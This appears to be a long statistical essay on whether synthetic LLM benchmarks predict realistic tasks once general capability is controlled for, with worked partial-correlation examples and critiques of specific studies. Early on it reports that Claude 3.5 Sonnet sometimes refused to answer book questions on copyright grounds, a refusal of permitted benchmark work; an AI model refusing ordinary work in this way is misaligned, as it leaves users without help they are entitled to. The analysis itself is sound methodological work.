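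Claude 3.5 Sonnet also distorts the full-sample correlation. It scored 94.7% on recall but only 12.6 on the book questions. Yen and colleagues found that it often ignored the requested answer format and sometimes refused to answer on copyright grounds. Excluding it raises the correlation from 0.55 to 0.71, but among the 14 remaining models that handle the full length, the correlation is only 0.11.

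Even an unsaturated retrieval test can miss why models fail on long documents. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), five models answered questions less accurately as the researchers added distracting text, even when the models could reproduce all the evidence word for word. The questions required retrieval, but poor retrieval didn't explain the drop in accuracy.

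### Five probes with nearly the same ranking

Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs*, report much higher correlations. They divide long-context reasoning into five skills and generate a synthetic probe for each. A program inserts random strings, called anchors, into unrelated documents and follows each anchor with a question with a known answer. In the retrieval probe, the model must answer the question that follows a given anchor. Other probes add misleading anchors, split one problem across several documents, select an anchor by logical conditions on where it appears, or require a calculation from several answers.

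The next table gives each probe's correlation with the models' average score on three realistic benchmarks, Loogle, LongBench-v2 and Loong. The last two rows are existing synthetic benchmarks, included for comparison.

| Synthetic task | Correlation with realistic average |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | 0.95 |
| Resisting interference | 0.94 |
| Calculation | 0.94 |
| Combining sources | 0.91 |
| Logic | 0.77 |
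| GSM-infinite | 0.70 |
| Oolong-synth | 0.17 |

The contrast with HELMET comes partly from the content of the needle test. A model has to find a question and solve it, whereas in HELMET it only has to repeat the planted fact. Example questions include a contour integral and the trace of a matrix. Scores on this test ranged from 5% to 74%, so it was far from saturated. Because it also tests mathematics, it probably loads heavily on general capability.

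The sample is 11 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, all built on Alibaba's Qwen models. With 11 independent models, the 95% interval would be about 0.81 to 0.99 for a correlation of 0.95, and about 0.17 to 0.92 for a correlation of 0.70. These models aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is greater. The probes' advantage over GSM-infinite could be due to chance. Their advantage over Oolong-synth is harder to attribute to chance, though a floor effect in such small models could also produce a correlation as low as 0.17.

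Xiao and colleagues take the high correlations as evidence that they have found the components of long-context reasoning. If they have, each probe should best predict the benchmark that requires the skill it tests. The probe for combining sources seems to fit this pattern, since it correlates at 0.99 with Loong, a benchmark of questions that span several documents.

But the other probes must predict Loong well too, because they rank the models so similarly. The paper's score table has 12 rows, since it lists Qwen3-32B twice with very different results. Across these rows, the probes for retrieval, interference, calculation and combining sources correlate with one another at 0.94 to 0.98. Correlations also constrain one another. If *A* correlates with *B* at *c*, and *B* with *Y* at *d*, then the correlation between *A* and *Y* is at least

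$$cd - \sqrt{(1-c^2)(1-d^2)}$$

With *d* = 0.99, this means the retrieval, interference and calculation probes correlate with Loong at 0.86 or more, whichever of the two Qwen3-32B rows the study used. That leaves little room for a relationship with Loong that is specific to combining sources.

The logic probe correlates less strongly with the others, at 0.81 to 0.92. Much of this difference comes from one row, the weaker Qwen3-32B result, which ranks tenth of 12 on retrieval but fifth on logic.

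A general factor would produce this pattern, but so would mathematical ability or a broad skill at handling long inputs. To distinguish these explanations, the study would have needed a test with short inputs, or at least an adjustment for model size. The paper calls GSM-infinite and Oolong-synth "generic baselines", but they are synthetic tasks, and neither can serve as a proxy for general capability. Without a proper baseline, the correlation of 0.95 can't be taken as evidence that the probe measures a skill specific to long documents.

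The paper's training experiment is more informative. Xiao and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 synthetic problems, and its average on six long-context benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 54.0%. Training the same model on two other datasets raised the average to 51.3% and 50.7%, so more than half of the gain doesn't require these synthetic problems. When the team left out the problems on combining sources, the trained model did worse on Loong than it had before training. This fits the correlation of 0.99, but the model also did worse on LongBench-v2 than it had before training.

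### Question answering before chatbots

An older study, *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2021), shows more clearly when synthetic tasks succeed and when they fail. It compared 32 benchmarks in which a system reads a passage and picks out the answer. The researchers trained and tested 20 modelling approaches, published between 2016 and 2020, separately on each benchmark, so each observation is an approach, not a finished model. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau and, as a rough guide, counted anything above 0.8 as high.

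Six benchmarks with questions from people had correlations of 0.69 to 0.94 with one another. Some program-generated tasks correlated just as strongly with one of the six, SQuAD, which asks questions about Wikipedia passages. A task that blanks out words in children's books had a correlation with SQuAD of 0.85 for common nouns and 0.88 for names. By comparison, SQuAD with only 1,000 training examples had a correlation of 0.77 with the full version.

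General capability was not measured separately, but pre-training is an obvious candidate for a proxy. Ten of the 20 approaches started from a model already trained on large amounts of text, such as BERT, and ten didn't. On SQuAD, every pre-trained approach scored above 81%, and all the others scored 73% or less. If a benchmark also ranked all the pre-trained approaches first but ordered each group at random, it would agree with SQuAD on the 100 pairs, out of 190, that contain one approach of each kind. The other 90 pairs would cancel out on average, so the average tau would be 100/190, or 0.53. A synthetic task could therefore reach 0.53 just by ranking pre-trained approaches above the others.

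Liu and colleagues also looked at the two groups separately, and three synthetic benchmarks gave very different results:

- **bAbI** consists of small puzzles about a simulated world. Its agreement with the human-written benchmarks was low because most approaches scored either nearly perfectly or close to chance, much as on HELMET's needle test. With ten times as much training data, nearly all of them were nearly perfect.
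- **FuzzySyntheticQA** has passages of random words. The question is a distorted copy of the words around the answer. It ranked the older approaches much as SQuAD did, but failed on the pre-trained ones because pre-training didn't improve performance. When the team used real Wikipedia passages instead, tau among the pre-trained approaches was still only −0.19.
- **WikidataSyntheticQA** strings together facts from a database, with different names for the same thing in the passage and the question. It isn't natural prose either, but it agreed well with SQuAD in both groups. Without the alternative names, every approach scored nearly perfectly.

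Liu and colleagues conclude that a synthetic benchmark agrees with natural ones only when it tests a skill that natural questions also require, such as recognising a paraphrase. This is plausible, and the agreement within both groups supports it better than a pooled correlation would. But the results also fit a more general explanation, that a synthetic benchmark agrees with natural ones if its scores differ enough between approaches and rise with general capability. Capability still varied within each group, so the comparison can't rule this out.

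### Games and retrieval systems

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) tests language models on six video games. The games have no planted answers, but a program can score them without a judge. The paper compares eight models' game results with their scores on 20 other benchmarks. Results on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, correlated strongly with mathematics and coding scores.

Three of the eight models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick) scored zero on Sokoban, even when software described the board to them in words. They were the only three that don't reason at length before answering. A benchmark that ranked the five reasoning models above these three, and ordered the models within each group at random, would correlate with Sokoban at about 0.74 on average. The strong correlations may therefore reflect little more than the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models.

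The researchers also predicted each game's ranking from five benchmark categories, including mathematics, coding and language. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.93 for Sokoban, but only 0.25 for the number puzzle 2048 and 0.30 for Super Mario Bros. These figures have little value as a capability baseline, because five predictors can fit eight models very closely by chance. In an ordinary regression, five unrelated predictors would explain 5/7 of the variance on average, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. (All the published weights are zero or positive. If the method required this, chance would produce a weaker fit.)

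Sokoban scores correlated with mathematics and coding scores across models, but a training experiment in the same paper casts further doubt on the idea that these tasks share a skill. After a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on Sokoban, its score on a web-shopping task rose from 7.0 to 19.1, while its score on school arithmetic barely changed and its score on a database-coding test fell from 25.0 to 17.5.

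van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, studied systems that retrieve passages from a document collection and give them to a language model, the generator, which writes the answer. Their "synthetic" questions and answers came from GPT-4o, so they aren't synthetic in the strict sense of a program planting a known answer. They compared these with questions from people on four datasets.

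When the systems differed only in their retrieval settings, synthetic and natural questions mostly produced similar rankings. The average rank correlation (tau) was 0.84 and 0.67 on two measures of word overlap in the answers, but only 0.08 on a measure of whether relevant passages came first. Across five generators with the same retrieval settings, the rankings often disagreed or even reversed.

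A general factor would predict better agreement on the generators than on the retrieval settings, since the five generators differ in general capability and the retrieval settings all use the same one. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the generated questions were too simple and specific, and that GPT-4o's writing style may have favoured GPT-4o. Differences in style can evidently outweigh differences in capability. But the good result for retrieval settings comes from only four systems. Giving the generator more passages usually helped on both kinds of question, and that alone produces much of the correlation.

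### Models that share a recipe

Two recent studies come closer to separating long-context skill from general capability because the models they compare are similar. *TrajLong* (2026) reports correlations across five versions of one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, each trained on different data. MRCR, a retrieval test, correlated at 0.72 with a web-research benchmark but negatively with two coding benchmarks. CorpusQA, which requires combining evidence from many places, correlated at 0.70 and 0.50 with the same coding benchmarks.

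This is the kind of selective pattern that the five probes lacked. With only five models, though, 14 of the 120 possible orderings give a correlation of 0.7 or more, so one that high would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The researchers compared several long-context tests with many agent tasks, so a few correlations of this size would be expected even if the tests and tasks were unrelated. MRCR also correlated at −0.56 with a second web search benchmark, where a retrieval skill should have helped.

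*Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) comes closest in this literature to providing a general-capability baseline. It took models with small differences in architecture and correlated their scores on short tests of science and general knowledge with their scores on HELMET and RULER at 32,000 tokens. No short test correlated strongly with either. Long-input performance can therefore vary for reasons that ordinary benchmarks don't detect. For example, one technique made training more stable but damaged performance on long inputs. Models this similar probably differ little in general capability, so the result is consistent with the strong general factor found in other samples. It also doesn't show that synthetic tasks would have predicted the natural ones any better.

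### Two strong claims

*Uncertainty-gated selection for block-sparse attention* (2026) cites HELMET for the claim that synthetic long-context tests are "*not* predictive of downstream performance", but uses a needle test as one of its main benchmarks. HELMET supports a narrower claim about simple tests. Its harder synthetic tasks predicted downstream performance better, and Yen and colleagues still recommend such tasks as a sanity check. WikidataSyntheticQA and the probes of Xiao and colleagues are clear counterexamples to the general claim.

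bAbI, FuzzySyntheticQA and Oolong-synth all predicted performance on natural tasks poorly, so general capability does not make nearly every synthetic task a good predictor. It can produce a high correlation only if the synthetic task distinguishes the models in the sample and more capable models do better on it. bAbI did not meet the first condition, and FuzzySyntheticQA did not meet the second, at least for pre-trained approaches. It is unclear why Oolong-synth predicted poorly.

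The published correlations are high where both conditions hold. But two tasks that each had a loading of 0.97 on general capability, only slightly above the highest loading Ilić and Gignac found, would correlate at 0.94 even with no specific link between them. None of the strong correlations here comes with a measure of general capability on the same models that could rule this out.

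## Removing general capability with partial correlations

A developer who knows the models' general capability can check how much of a correlation it explains with a few lines of arithmetic. In the one-factor model, the correlation between a synthetic score *X* and a natural score *Y* is the product of their loadings plus a contribution from *s*, the correlation between their specific parts. Nobody observes the loadings directly, but a developer can replace them with each score's correlation with a capability proxy *Z*, such as a broad benchmark. Solving for *s* then gives the partial correlation:

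$$r_{XY\cdot Z} = \frac{r_{XY} - r_{XZ}\,r_{YZ}}{\sqrt{1-r_{XZ}^2}\;\sqrt{1-r_{YZ}^2}}$$

The numerator is the observed correlation minus the correlation that general capability alone would produce. The denominator rescales this difference to account for the variance left in each score after removing the proxy's contribution.

Suppose the two scores correlate with each other at 0.88 and with the proxy at 0.90 and 0.85, which are the loadings from the earlier example. The numerator is 0.88 − 0.765, or 0.115. The denominator is 0.436 × 0.527, or 0.230, so the partial correlation is 0.50. This exactly matches the value of *s* that produced the 0.88, but only because the proxy here measures general capability without error.

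### Regression and residuals

With several controls, it is easier to use regression:

1. Fit a line that predicts the synthetic score from the proxy, and subtract the prediction from each model's actual score. The difference is the model's residual.
2. Do the same for the natural score.
3. Correlate the two sets of residuals.

If a model's proxy score is one standard deviation above average, the regression lines predict that it will score 0.90 standard deviations above average on the synthetic task and 0.85 on the natural one. If it scores 1.20 and 1.00 instead, its residuals are 0.30 and 0.15, so it did better than predicted on both tasks. A positive partial correlation means that models that do better than predicted on one task tend to do so on the other.

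*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) uses this method to compare tests on data unlike a model's training data. A model that does well on familiar data usually does better on all such tests, so the study regresses out performance on familiar data before correlating the test results. The control variable can also be categorical. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) controls for the dataset each observation comes from, which amounts to subtracting each dataset's average. One can control for model family in the same way, by subtracting each family's average.

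### A version for ranks

To compute a partial Spearman correlation, the researcher converts all three variables to ranks and then follows the same steps. In the six-model example, the trivia quiz can serve as a crude proxy for general capability. The next table shows the difference between each model's rank and the rank the quiz predicts. Rank 1 is the best, so a negative number means that a model did better than predicted.

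| Model | Quiz rank | Needle test, difference | Report questions, difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1.26 | −1.17 |
| B | 3 | −1.09 | −0.06 |
| C | 1 | 1.57 | 0.71 |
| D | 4 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| E | 5 | 0.26 | 1.17 |
| F | 6 | 0.43 | −0.71 |

The differences correlate at 0.58, compared with 0.886 for the original ranks. On both tasks, Model A did better than its quiz rank predicts and Model C did worse. But with only six models, chance would produce a partial correlation at least this strong roughly 30% of the time.

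Ranks help when the relationship with the proxy is curved. Suppose five models score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on the proxy. Their needle scores are 10, 50, 80, 95 and 100, and their scores on the report questions are 5, 30, 45, 51 and 53. Both tasks level off as capability rises, so a straight line overestimates scores at both ends and underestimates them in the middle. The residuals therefore correlate at 0.99, although nothing in the data suggests a link beyond general capability. With ranks, the three orders are identical, so every residual is zero, leaving nothing to correlate.

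Real results can also depend on this choice. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) studies which pairs of models fail together, controlling for the models' capability. Its main correlation is −0.026 with a straight-line control, −0.110 with a quadratic curve and −0.143 with ranks. All three are weak, but the last is more than five times the first. *Responsible Partialling* warns that researchers seldom check whether the regressions behind a partial correlation fit the data. A plot of each score against the proxy would show a bend like the one in the example, and any single model with a large influence on the line.

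The rank version also has a theoretical weakness. Liu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Covariate-Adjusted Spearman's Rank Correlation with Probability-Scale Residuals*, argue that the usual partial Spearman correlation doesn't estimate any sensible population quantity. Their alternative uses a different residual, which for a language model would be the probability that another model of the same capability scores lower, minus the probability that it scores higher. The problem is small if the scores are jointly normal. In the running example, the usual rank version would give 0.50 in a very large sample, and 0.01 instead of zero if there were no specific link.

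### Semi-partial correlation

A semi-partial correlation removes the proxy from only one of the two scores. The other score stays as it is, so one square root drops out of the denominator. Which one depends on the score that the researcher adjusts, so the running example gives three different answers:

| Adjusted for the proxy | Correlation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores | 0.50 | Whether models with higher synthetic scores do better on the natural task than other models of the same capability |
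| Synthetic score only | 0.26 | How much the synthetic score adds to a prediction of the natural score from the proxy |
| Natural score only | 0.22 | How well the raw synthetic score identifies models that beat the natural score predicted from the proxy |

The partial correlation of 0.50 is the most useful to a buyer choosing between two models of similar capability. Its square is 0.25, so the synthetic score explains a quarter of the variation in the natural score that the proxy leaves unexplained.

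The 0.26 is useful to someone who already has a general capability index and is deciding whether to run the synthetic task as well. Its square, about 0.07, is the share of the natural score's variance that the synthetic task explains beyond what the index explains. The index alone explains 72%, and the two together explain 79%.

The 0.22 is lower because 81% of the variance in the raw synthetic score comes from general capability, which is uncorrelated with the adjusted natural score. The 0.22 equals the partial correlation multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r_{XZ}^2}$, which is 0.436 here. With the same partial correlation, a synthetic task that correlated only 0.50 with the proxy would get 0.43. This version therefore penalises a task for measuring general capability, even if the task also contains specific information that a regression could extract. The penalty makes sense if people use the raw score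 by itself to measure the specific skill.

The phrase "the correlation after controlling for capability" could mean any of these, and a reader who mistakes 0.22 for a partial correlation would think the link is less than half as strong as it is. A paper therefore needs to state which score it adjusted. It is easy to adjust the wrong one by accident, because the function *spcor* in Kim's *ppcor* package (2015) removes the control from the second variable only, so swapping the two variables changes the result.

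*Gold vs. Translation* reports how much variance a proxy benchmark explains beyond that explained by the logarithm of the number of parameters and scores on Belebele, a reading test that exists in many languages. Adding the proxy raised the explained variance in scores on Swedish school tests by an average of 14 percentage points for culturally neutral questions and 6 points for culturally specific ones. For a test of facts about Sweden, the increases were 0.7 and 4.6 points, and neither was statistically significant. The study's partial correlations showed the same contrast between the two tests.

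### How many models are needed

Fisher's transformation also works for partial correlations. According to *The POWER Procedure*, part of the documentation for SAS's statistics software, the variance of the transformed correlation is 1/(*n* − 3 − *p*), where *n* is the number of models and *p* is the number of controls. Adding a control therefore increases the variance as much as removing one model. With one control, a study needs about 30 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.5 at the usual 5% significance level, and about 86 to detect one of 0.3. It needs more if some of the models belong to the same family.

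It takes about 62 models to detect the same specific link by comparing the raw correlation of 0.88 with 0.765, roughly twice as many as the partial correlation needs. The partial correlation needs fewer because the regression removes whatever differences in general capability occur in the sample, while the comparison with 0.765 has to allow for these differences being unusually large or small.

Most published comparisons still include too few models for reliable partial correlations. With 12 models, a partial correlation of 0.50 has a 95% interval from about −0.14 to 0.85, and the true value would have to be at least about 0.76 to have an 80% chance of being detected. With HELMET's 35 models, that threshold would fall to about 0.46 if the models were independent.

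A semi-partial correlation is smaller than the partial one, but the evidence for a link is equally strong. Britto, in *Letter to the editor*, makes this point against a formula in Kim's package. The partial and semi-partial correlations have the same numerator and differ only in their denominators, so if one is zero, so are the others. They should therefore share one test statistic:

$$t = r_{XY\cdot Z}\sqrt{\frac{n-2-p}{1-r_{XY\cdot Z}^2}}$$

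Kim's formula uses the semi-partial correlation in this expression instead of the partial one. With 30 models, the running example's partial correlation of 0.50 gives *t* = 3.0 and *p* = 0.006, while its semi-partial correlation of 0.22 gives *t* = 1.2 and *p* = 0.26. A developer who used Kim's formula would wrongly conclude that the synthetic task adds nothing detectable. The error is largest for tasks that correlate strongly with general capability.

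### Word tests as predictors of creativity

The clearest worked case comes from tests of creativity. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, gave 55 instruction-tuned models from ten developers a set of short word tests that a program can score:

- The **Divergent Association Task** asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. The score is the average distance between the words in an embedding, a numerical map in which related words lie close together. A variant also requires the nouns to fit a cue word.
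- **PACE** asks for chains of free associations, such as rock, stone, pebble, beach. The program scores how far each chain wanders.
- The **Remote Associates Test** gives three words and asks for one that connects them. For "cottage", "swiss" and "cake", the answer is "cheese".

Only the Remote Associates Test has known answers, so the others aren't strictly synthetic tasks. But they have the same appeal, because nobody has to judge the answers, and developers defend them in the same way. PACE had already shown a rank correlation of about 0.74 with a creative writing benchmark, but it also correlated at about 0.66 with general capability.

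Schapiro and colleagues compared the tests with seven benchmarks of creative work. Three cover creative writing, two cover the variety of a model's answers to open-ended questions, one covers combining unrelated ideas, and one covers proposing research ideas. They call a test's raw Pearson correlation with a benchmark its "validity". Its "specificity" is the semi-partial correlation that adjusts only the benchmark score for MMLU-Pro, the hard test of general knowledge. This corresponds to the 0.22 in the running example.

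The next table gives the results for creative writing, with the raw correlation first in each cell and the adjusted one second. Unlike Chatbot Arena, the other two benchmarks use AI models as judges, and Mazur's benchmark also checks whether a story includes required elements such as particular characters and objects.

| | Chatbot Arena | EQ-Bench | Mazur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergent Association Task | 0.49, 0.39 | 0.76, 0.53 | 0.61, 0.68 |
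| PACE | 0.71, 0.41 | 0.71, 0.30 | 0.76, 0.52 |
| Remote Associates Test | 0.62, 0.15 | 0.44, 0.08 | 0.51, 0.28 |
| Benchmark's correlation with MMLU-Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.47 |

Every raw correlation between a test and a benchmark in the table is statistically significant. A developer of the Remote Associates Test could have cited its raw correlations of 0.44 to 0.62 as support, but they fall to between 0.08 and 0.28 after adjusting for general capability, and none is significant. The Divergent Association Task has adjusted correlations of 0.39 to 0.68, all significant. On Chatbot Arena, it has the lowest raw correlation of the three tests but a much higher adjusted correlation than the Remote Associates Test, so choosing between those two by raw correlation would favor the one with less information beyond general capability.

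Schapiro and colleagues conclude that the Remote Associates Test is effectively a proxy for general capability. They rely on the significance test that Britto disputes, which is too strict. Calculated from the published figures, the partial correlations for the Remote Associates Test would be about 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. These still aren't significant, but the samples are too small to rule out a moderate link that general capability doesn't explain, especially for Mazur's benchmark. Correcting the significance test matters more for PACE on EQ-Bench, where the partial correlation would be about 0.4, close to the threshold for significance.

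These conversions are rough because the samples are uneven. The raw correlations come from 54 models on Chatbot Arena, 35 on EQ-Bench and 21 on Mazur's benchmark. The adjusted ones come from fewer, since not every model has an MMLU-Pro score. The three pairs of figures in the top row are consistent only if the Divergent Association Task's correlation with MMLU-Pro is about 0.34 among the Chatbot Arena models, 0.55 among the EQ-Bench models and nearly zero among the Mazur models. Some of the differences between columns probably reflect which models each benchmark covers. The near-zero correlation also illustrates how an adjustment can raise a correlation. If a test is unrelated to general capability, it predicts benchmark scores better once capability has been removed from them.

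The good result for the Divergent Association Task also depends on which embedding the program uses to measure distance between words. The table uses an average over three embeddings. With GloVe alone, the embedding that the task's inventors used, the adjusted correlations are 0.29, 0.31 and 0.55, and only the last is significant. The paper reports 42 adjusted correlations in its main analysis, and six are significant. About two would be significant by chance if no test had a specific link to any benchmark. MMLU-Pro is the only control, so any part of general capability that it misses could still contribute to those six.

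Outside creative writing, no adjusted correlation was significant. On combining ideas, the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.14 for the Remote Associates Test and from 0.70 to 0.22 for PACE. On research ideas, only PACE had a significant correlation even before the adjustment. But as Schapiro and colleagues point out, with 20 to 22 models the analysis could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.56 or more. Weaker correlations may therefore exist.

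No test predicted variety in a model's answers, with or without the adjustment, not even the Divergent Association Task, which asks for variety. A model can score well on that task with the same few words every time. GPT-5.4, the top scorer, used "quasar" in 39 of 40 responses at one setting. Across five base models, instruction tuning raised the average score from 77.4 to 81.4 but reduced the number of distinct words over 40 responses from 296 to 97.

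The Divergent Association Task also doesn't require creativity in any obvious sense. A simple program that keeps adding the word furthest from those already chosen scores 94.1, while the language models average 81.1 and people 78.4. So even if the task adds information about creative writing, that is poor evidence that the two require the same skill.

### The limit on specificity

Schapiro and colleagues also prove that a test's raw correlation with a benchmark limits its possible semi-partial correlation. Let *v* be the raw correlation, and *R* the correlation between the benchmark and its prediction from general capability. Then, for a test with a positive raw correlation,

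$$|q| \le v\,\sqrt{1-R^2} + \sqrt{1-v^2}\;|R|$$

where *q* is the semi-partial correlation with only the benchmark adjusted. The proof rests on the fact that three variables can't have just any combination of correlations. If a test closely tracks a benchmark, and the benchmark closely tracks general capability, then the test must track general capability to some extent. If *a* is the test's correlation with capability, the lowest value it can have is

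$$a_{\min} = vR - \sqrt{(1-v^2)(1-R^2)}$$

The semi-partial correlation is $(v - aR)/\sqrt{1-R^2}$. When *R* is positive, this is largest when *a* is smallest, so substituting the minimum value of *a* gives the bound.

Chatbot Arena's creative writing scores correlate with MMLU-Pro at 0.87. A test that reproduced these scores perfectly would have *v* = 1. The second term would then be zero, and the semi-partial correlation would be √(1 − 0.87²), or about 0.49. No test could predict the scores better, but general capability accounts for 76% of the variance in both the benchmark and its perfect copy, and the adjusted benchmark contains only the other 24%. An adjusted correlation of 0.39 is therefore not far below what a perfect copy would get, though it looks modest on a scale from 0 to 1.

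The ceiling rises quickly when the raw correlation is less than perfect. The same proof gives a minimum, which has a minus sign between the two terms. The next table shows the possible range of the semi-partial correlation for the three creative writing benchmarks.

| Raw correlation | Chatbot Arena (*R* = 0.87) | EQ-Bench (*R* = 0.77) | Mazur (*R* = 0.47) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
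| 0.95 | 0.20 to 0.74 | 0.37 to 0.85 | 0.69 to 0.99 |
| 0.88 | 0.02 to 0.85 | 0.20 to 0.93 | 0.55 to 1.00 |
| 0.70 | −0.28 to 0.97 | −0.10 to 1.00 | 0.28 to 0.95 |

At realistic raw correlations, the ceiling on the semi-partial correlation is rarely restrictive, and the minimum is more informative. A test with a raw correlation of 0.88 with Chatbot Arena could carry almost no specific information or a great deal. The same correlation with Mazur's benchmark guarantees a semi-partial correlation of at least 0.55 in that sample. In general, the minimum is above zero whenever the test correlates more strongly with the benchmark than the capability proxy does.

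The limit of 0.49 applies only to the semi-partial correlation. A perfect copy of a benchmark would leave the same residuals as the benchmark, so their partial correlation would be 1. Researchers comparing one test across several natural benchmarks should therefore report the partial correlation as well. Otherwise, a test can seem less specific on one benchmark only because that benchmark depends more on general capability.

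### Choosing the natural task

A developer who wants to show that a synthetic task measures something specific should choose natural tasks that general capability doesn't predict too well. General capability leaves 24% of the variance unexplained in Chatbot Arena scores, 41% in EQ-Bench and 78% in Mazur's benchmark. For a needle test, the developer could use company-report questions on which models of similar general capability get clearly different scores.

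A low correlation with general capability isn't enough, though, because a noisy benchmark has one too. The research-ideas benchmark correlates with MMLU-Pro at only 0.18, which leaves 97% of its variance unexplained, yet none of the word tests had a significant adjusted correlation with it. The remaining variance could be noise, or a real skill that none of these tests measures. The developer can tell which by splitting the natural benchmark into two halves, removing general capability from both and correlating the results. If the halves don't correlate, the remaining variance contains nothing stable for a synthetic task to predict. The developer should also choose the natural tasks before seeing how the synthetic task correlates with them, since anyone who tries enough targets will find a high adjusted correlation by chance.

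## Choosing the measure of general capability to control for

In the running example, the proxy measured general capability without error, so the partial correlation recovered the specific link exactly. Every real proxy has some error. Schapiro and colleagues used a test of general knowledge, while other researchers use parameter counts or release dates. The choice of proxy can affect whether a synthetic task seems to provide any information beyond general capability.

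### What an imperfect proxy leaves behind

Suppose the synthetic and the natural task both have loadings of 0.90 and share nothing specific. They correlate at 0.81, all of it from general capability. If the proxy's own loading is *c*, it correlates with each task at 0.90*c*, and the partial correlation is

$$r_{XY\cdot Z} = \frac{0.81\,(1-c^2)}{1-0.81\,c^2}$$

The partial correlation is zero only if *c* is 1. It is 0.61 with a loading of 0.80, 0.29 with 0.95, and still 0.08 with 0.99. The regression removes only the part of general capability that the proxy captures. The rest stays in both sets of residuals and makes them correlate.

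Psychologists have the same problem when they claim that a new questionnaire has incremental validity, meaning that it adds predictive power beyond an established one. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) used simulations to show that the usual regressions produce false positives at very high rates, sometimes close to 100%. The rates were highest in large samples, where most researchers would feel safest. Westfall and Yarkoni suspect that many published claims of incremental validity are spurious.

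The next table shows why, using the two tasks that have loadings of 0.90 and no specific link. Each percentage is the chance, calculated with Fisher's transformation, of finding a "significant" partial correlation if the models are independent.

| Proxy's loading | Partial correlation | 12 models | 100 models | 4,395 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.61 | 51% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 14% | 84% | over 99% |
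| 0.99 | 0.08 | 6% | 12% | over 99% |

Adding more models makes the estimate of the leftover correlation more precise but doesn't reduce the correlation itself. On a leaderboard with thousands of models, a significant partial correlation is almost guaranteed, so the *p*-value is very weak evidence of a specific link.

Westfall and Yarkoni also found that error rates were highest when measures were moderately reliable rather than least reliable. The one-factor model gives the same pattern. Suppose the proxy would be perfect without noise, and all three scores have the same share of noise. If noise makes up 10% of the variance, the partial correlation that remains after controlling for the proxy is 0.21. It rises to 0.28 at 30% noise, then falls to 0.18 at 70%, because scores that noisy correlate only weakly with each other.

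Testing models of similar capability reduces the confounding but doesn't remove it. If general capability has 0.4 of its original spread, the correlation between the two tasks falls to 0.41. Controlling for the proxy that had a loading of 0.80 in the full population lowers it only to 0.35. A developer could easily say that the correlation survives the adjustment, but the adjustment is weak because the proxy mostly measures things other than general capability in a sample this narrow.

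### The candidates

A proxy for general capability is better the higher its loading on the general factor, as long as it doesn't also measure the skill under study, but researchers can't always get the best one.

| Proxy | Where it comes from | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| One broad benchmark | The same questions for every model | For almost any model, until scores reach the ceiling |
| First component of a battery | A weighted sum of several benchmarks | When every model has a score on every benchmark |
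| Epoch Capabilities Index | One scale fitted to scattered published scores | For models with at least four scores |
| Parameter count or training compute | Developers' disclosures, or estimates | Mostly for open models, even before anyone tests them |
| Release date | Announcements | For every released model |

A single benchmark is the easiest control to use, but its scores also reflect noise and skills specific to its subject. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the average benchmark loading on the general factor was 0.81. Controlling for a benchmark with that loading would leave a partial correlation of 0.59 between the two tasks above.

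Averaging benchmarks helps because their specific parts partly cancel. If *K* benchmarks each have a loading of $\ell$ and their specific parts are unrelated, the loading of their average is

$$c_K = \sqrt{\frac{K\ell^2}{K\ell^2 + 1 - \ell^2}}$$

With a typical loading of 0.81, the average of five benchmarks correlates at 0.95 with the general factor, but a correlation of 0.99 takes 26 benchmarks. The benchmarks also have to test different skills, since five mathematics tests would mostly share the same mathematics-specific variance, which averaging doesn't remove.

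### A battery: *Safetywashing*

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used such a battery to ask whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything besides capability. They standardised the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, school arithmetic and medicine, and several tests of common sense. Each model's "capabilities score" was its position on the first principal component, which accounted for 70.8% of the variance. For 27 base models, the first component accounted for 78.3%.

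The chat models' scores on different capability benchmarks correlated at 0.675 on average. From this, the formula above gives the battery a loading of about 0.98, so controlling for it would leave a partial correlation of about 0.14 between two tasks with loadings of 0.90. That is much less than would remain after controlling for a single benchmark. But the estimate assumes that the parts specific to each of the 12 benchmarks are unrelated, which is doubtful because so many of them test commonsense.

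About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The rank correlation with the capabilities score was 0.79 for MT-Bench, the set of test conversations, and 0.82 for a test of logical inference with deliberately difficult examples. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its rules, correlated negatively, at −0.28 to −0.43. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the individual figures may no longer hold.

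Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score correlated at 0.955 with accuracy on the same questions, while the root-mean-square calibration error correlated at only 0.20. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration term and a second term that shrinks when the model is confident and right, so across models it mostly tracks accuracy. The root-mean-square calibration error omits the second term. The developer of a synthetic task can sometimes remove general capability in the same way, by changing the scoring, and then doesn't need a proxy for it.

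The study reports only how strongly each safety benchmark correlates with capability, which is one of the three correlations needed to calculate a partial correlation. It can give reason to suspect that a test measures general capability, but it can't show whether the test adds any information beyond that. Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good.

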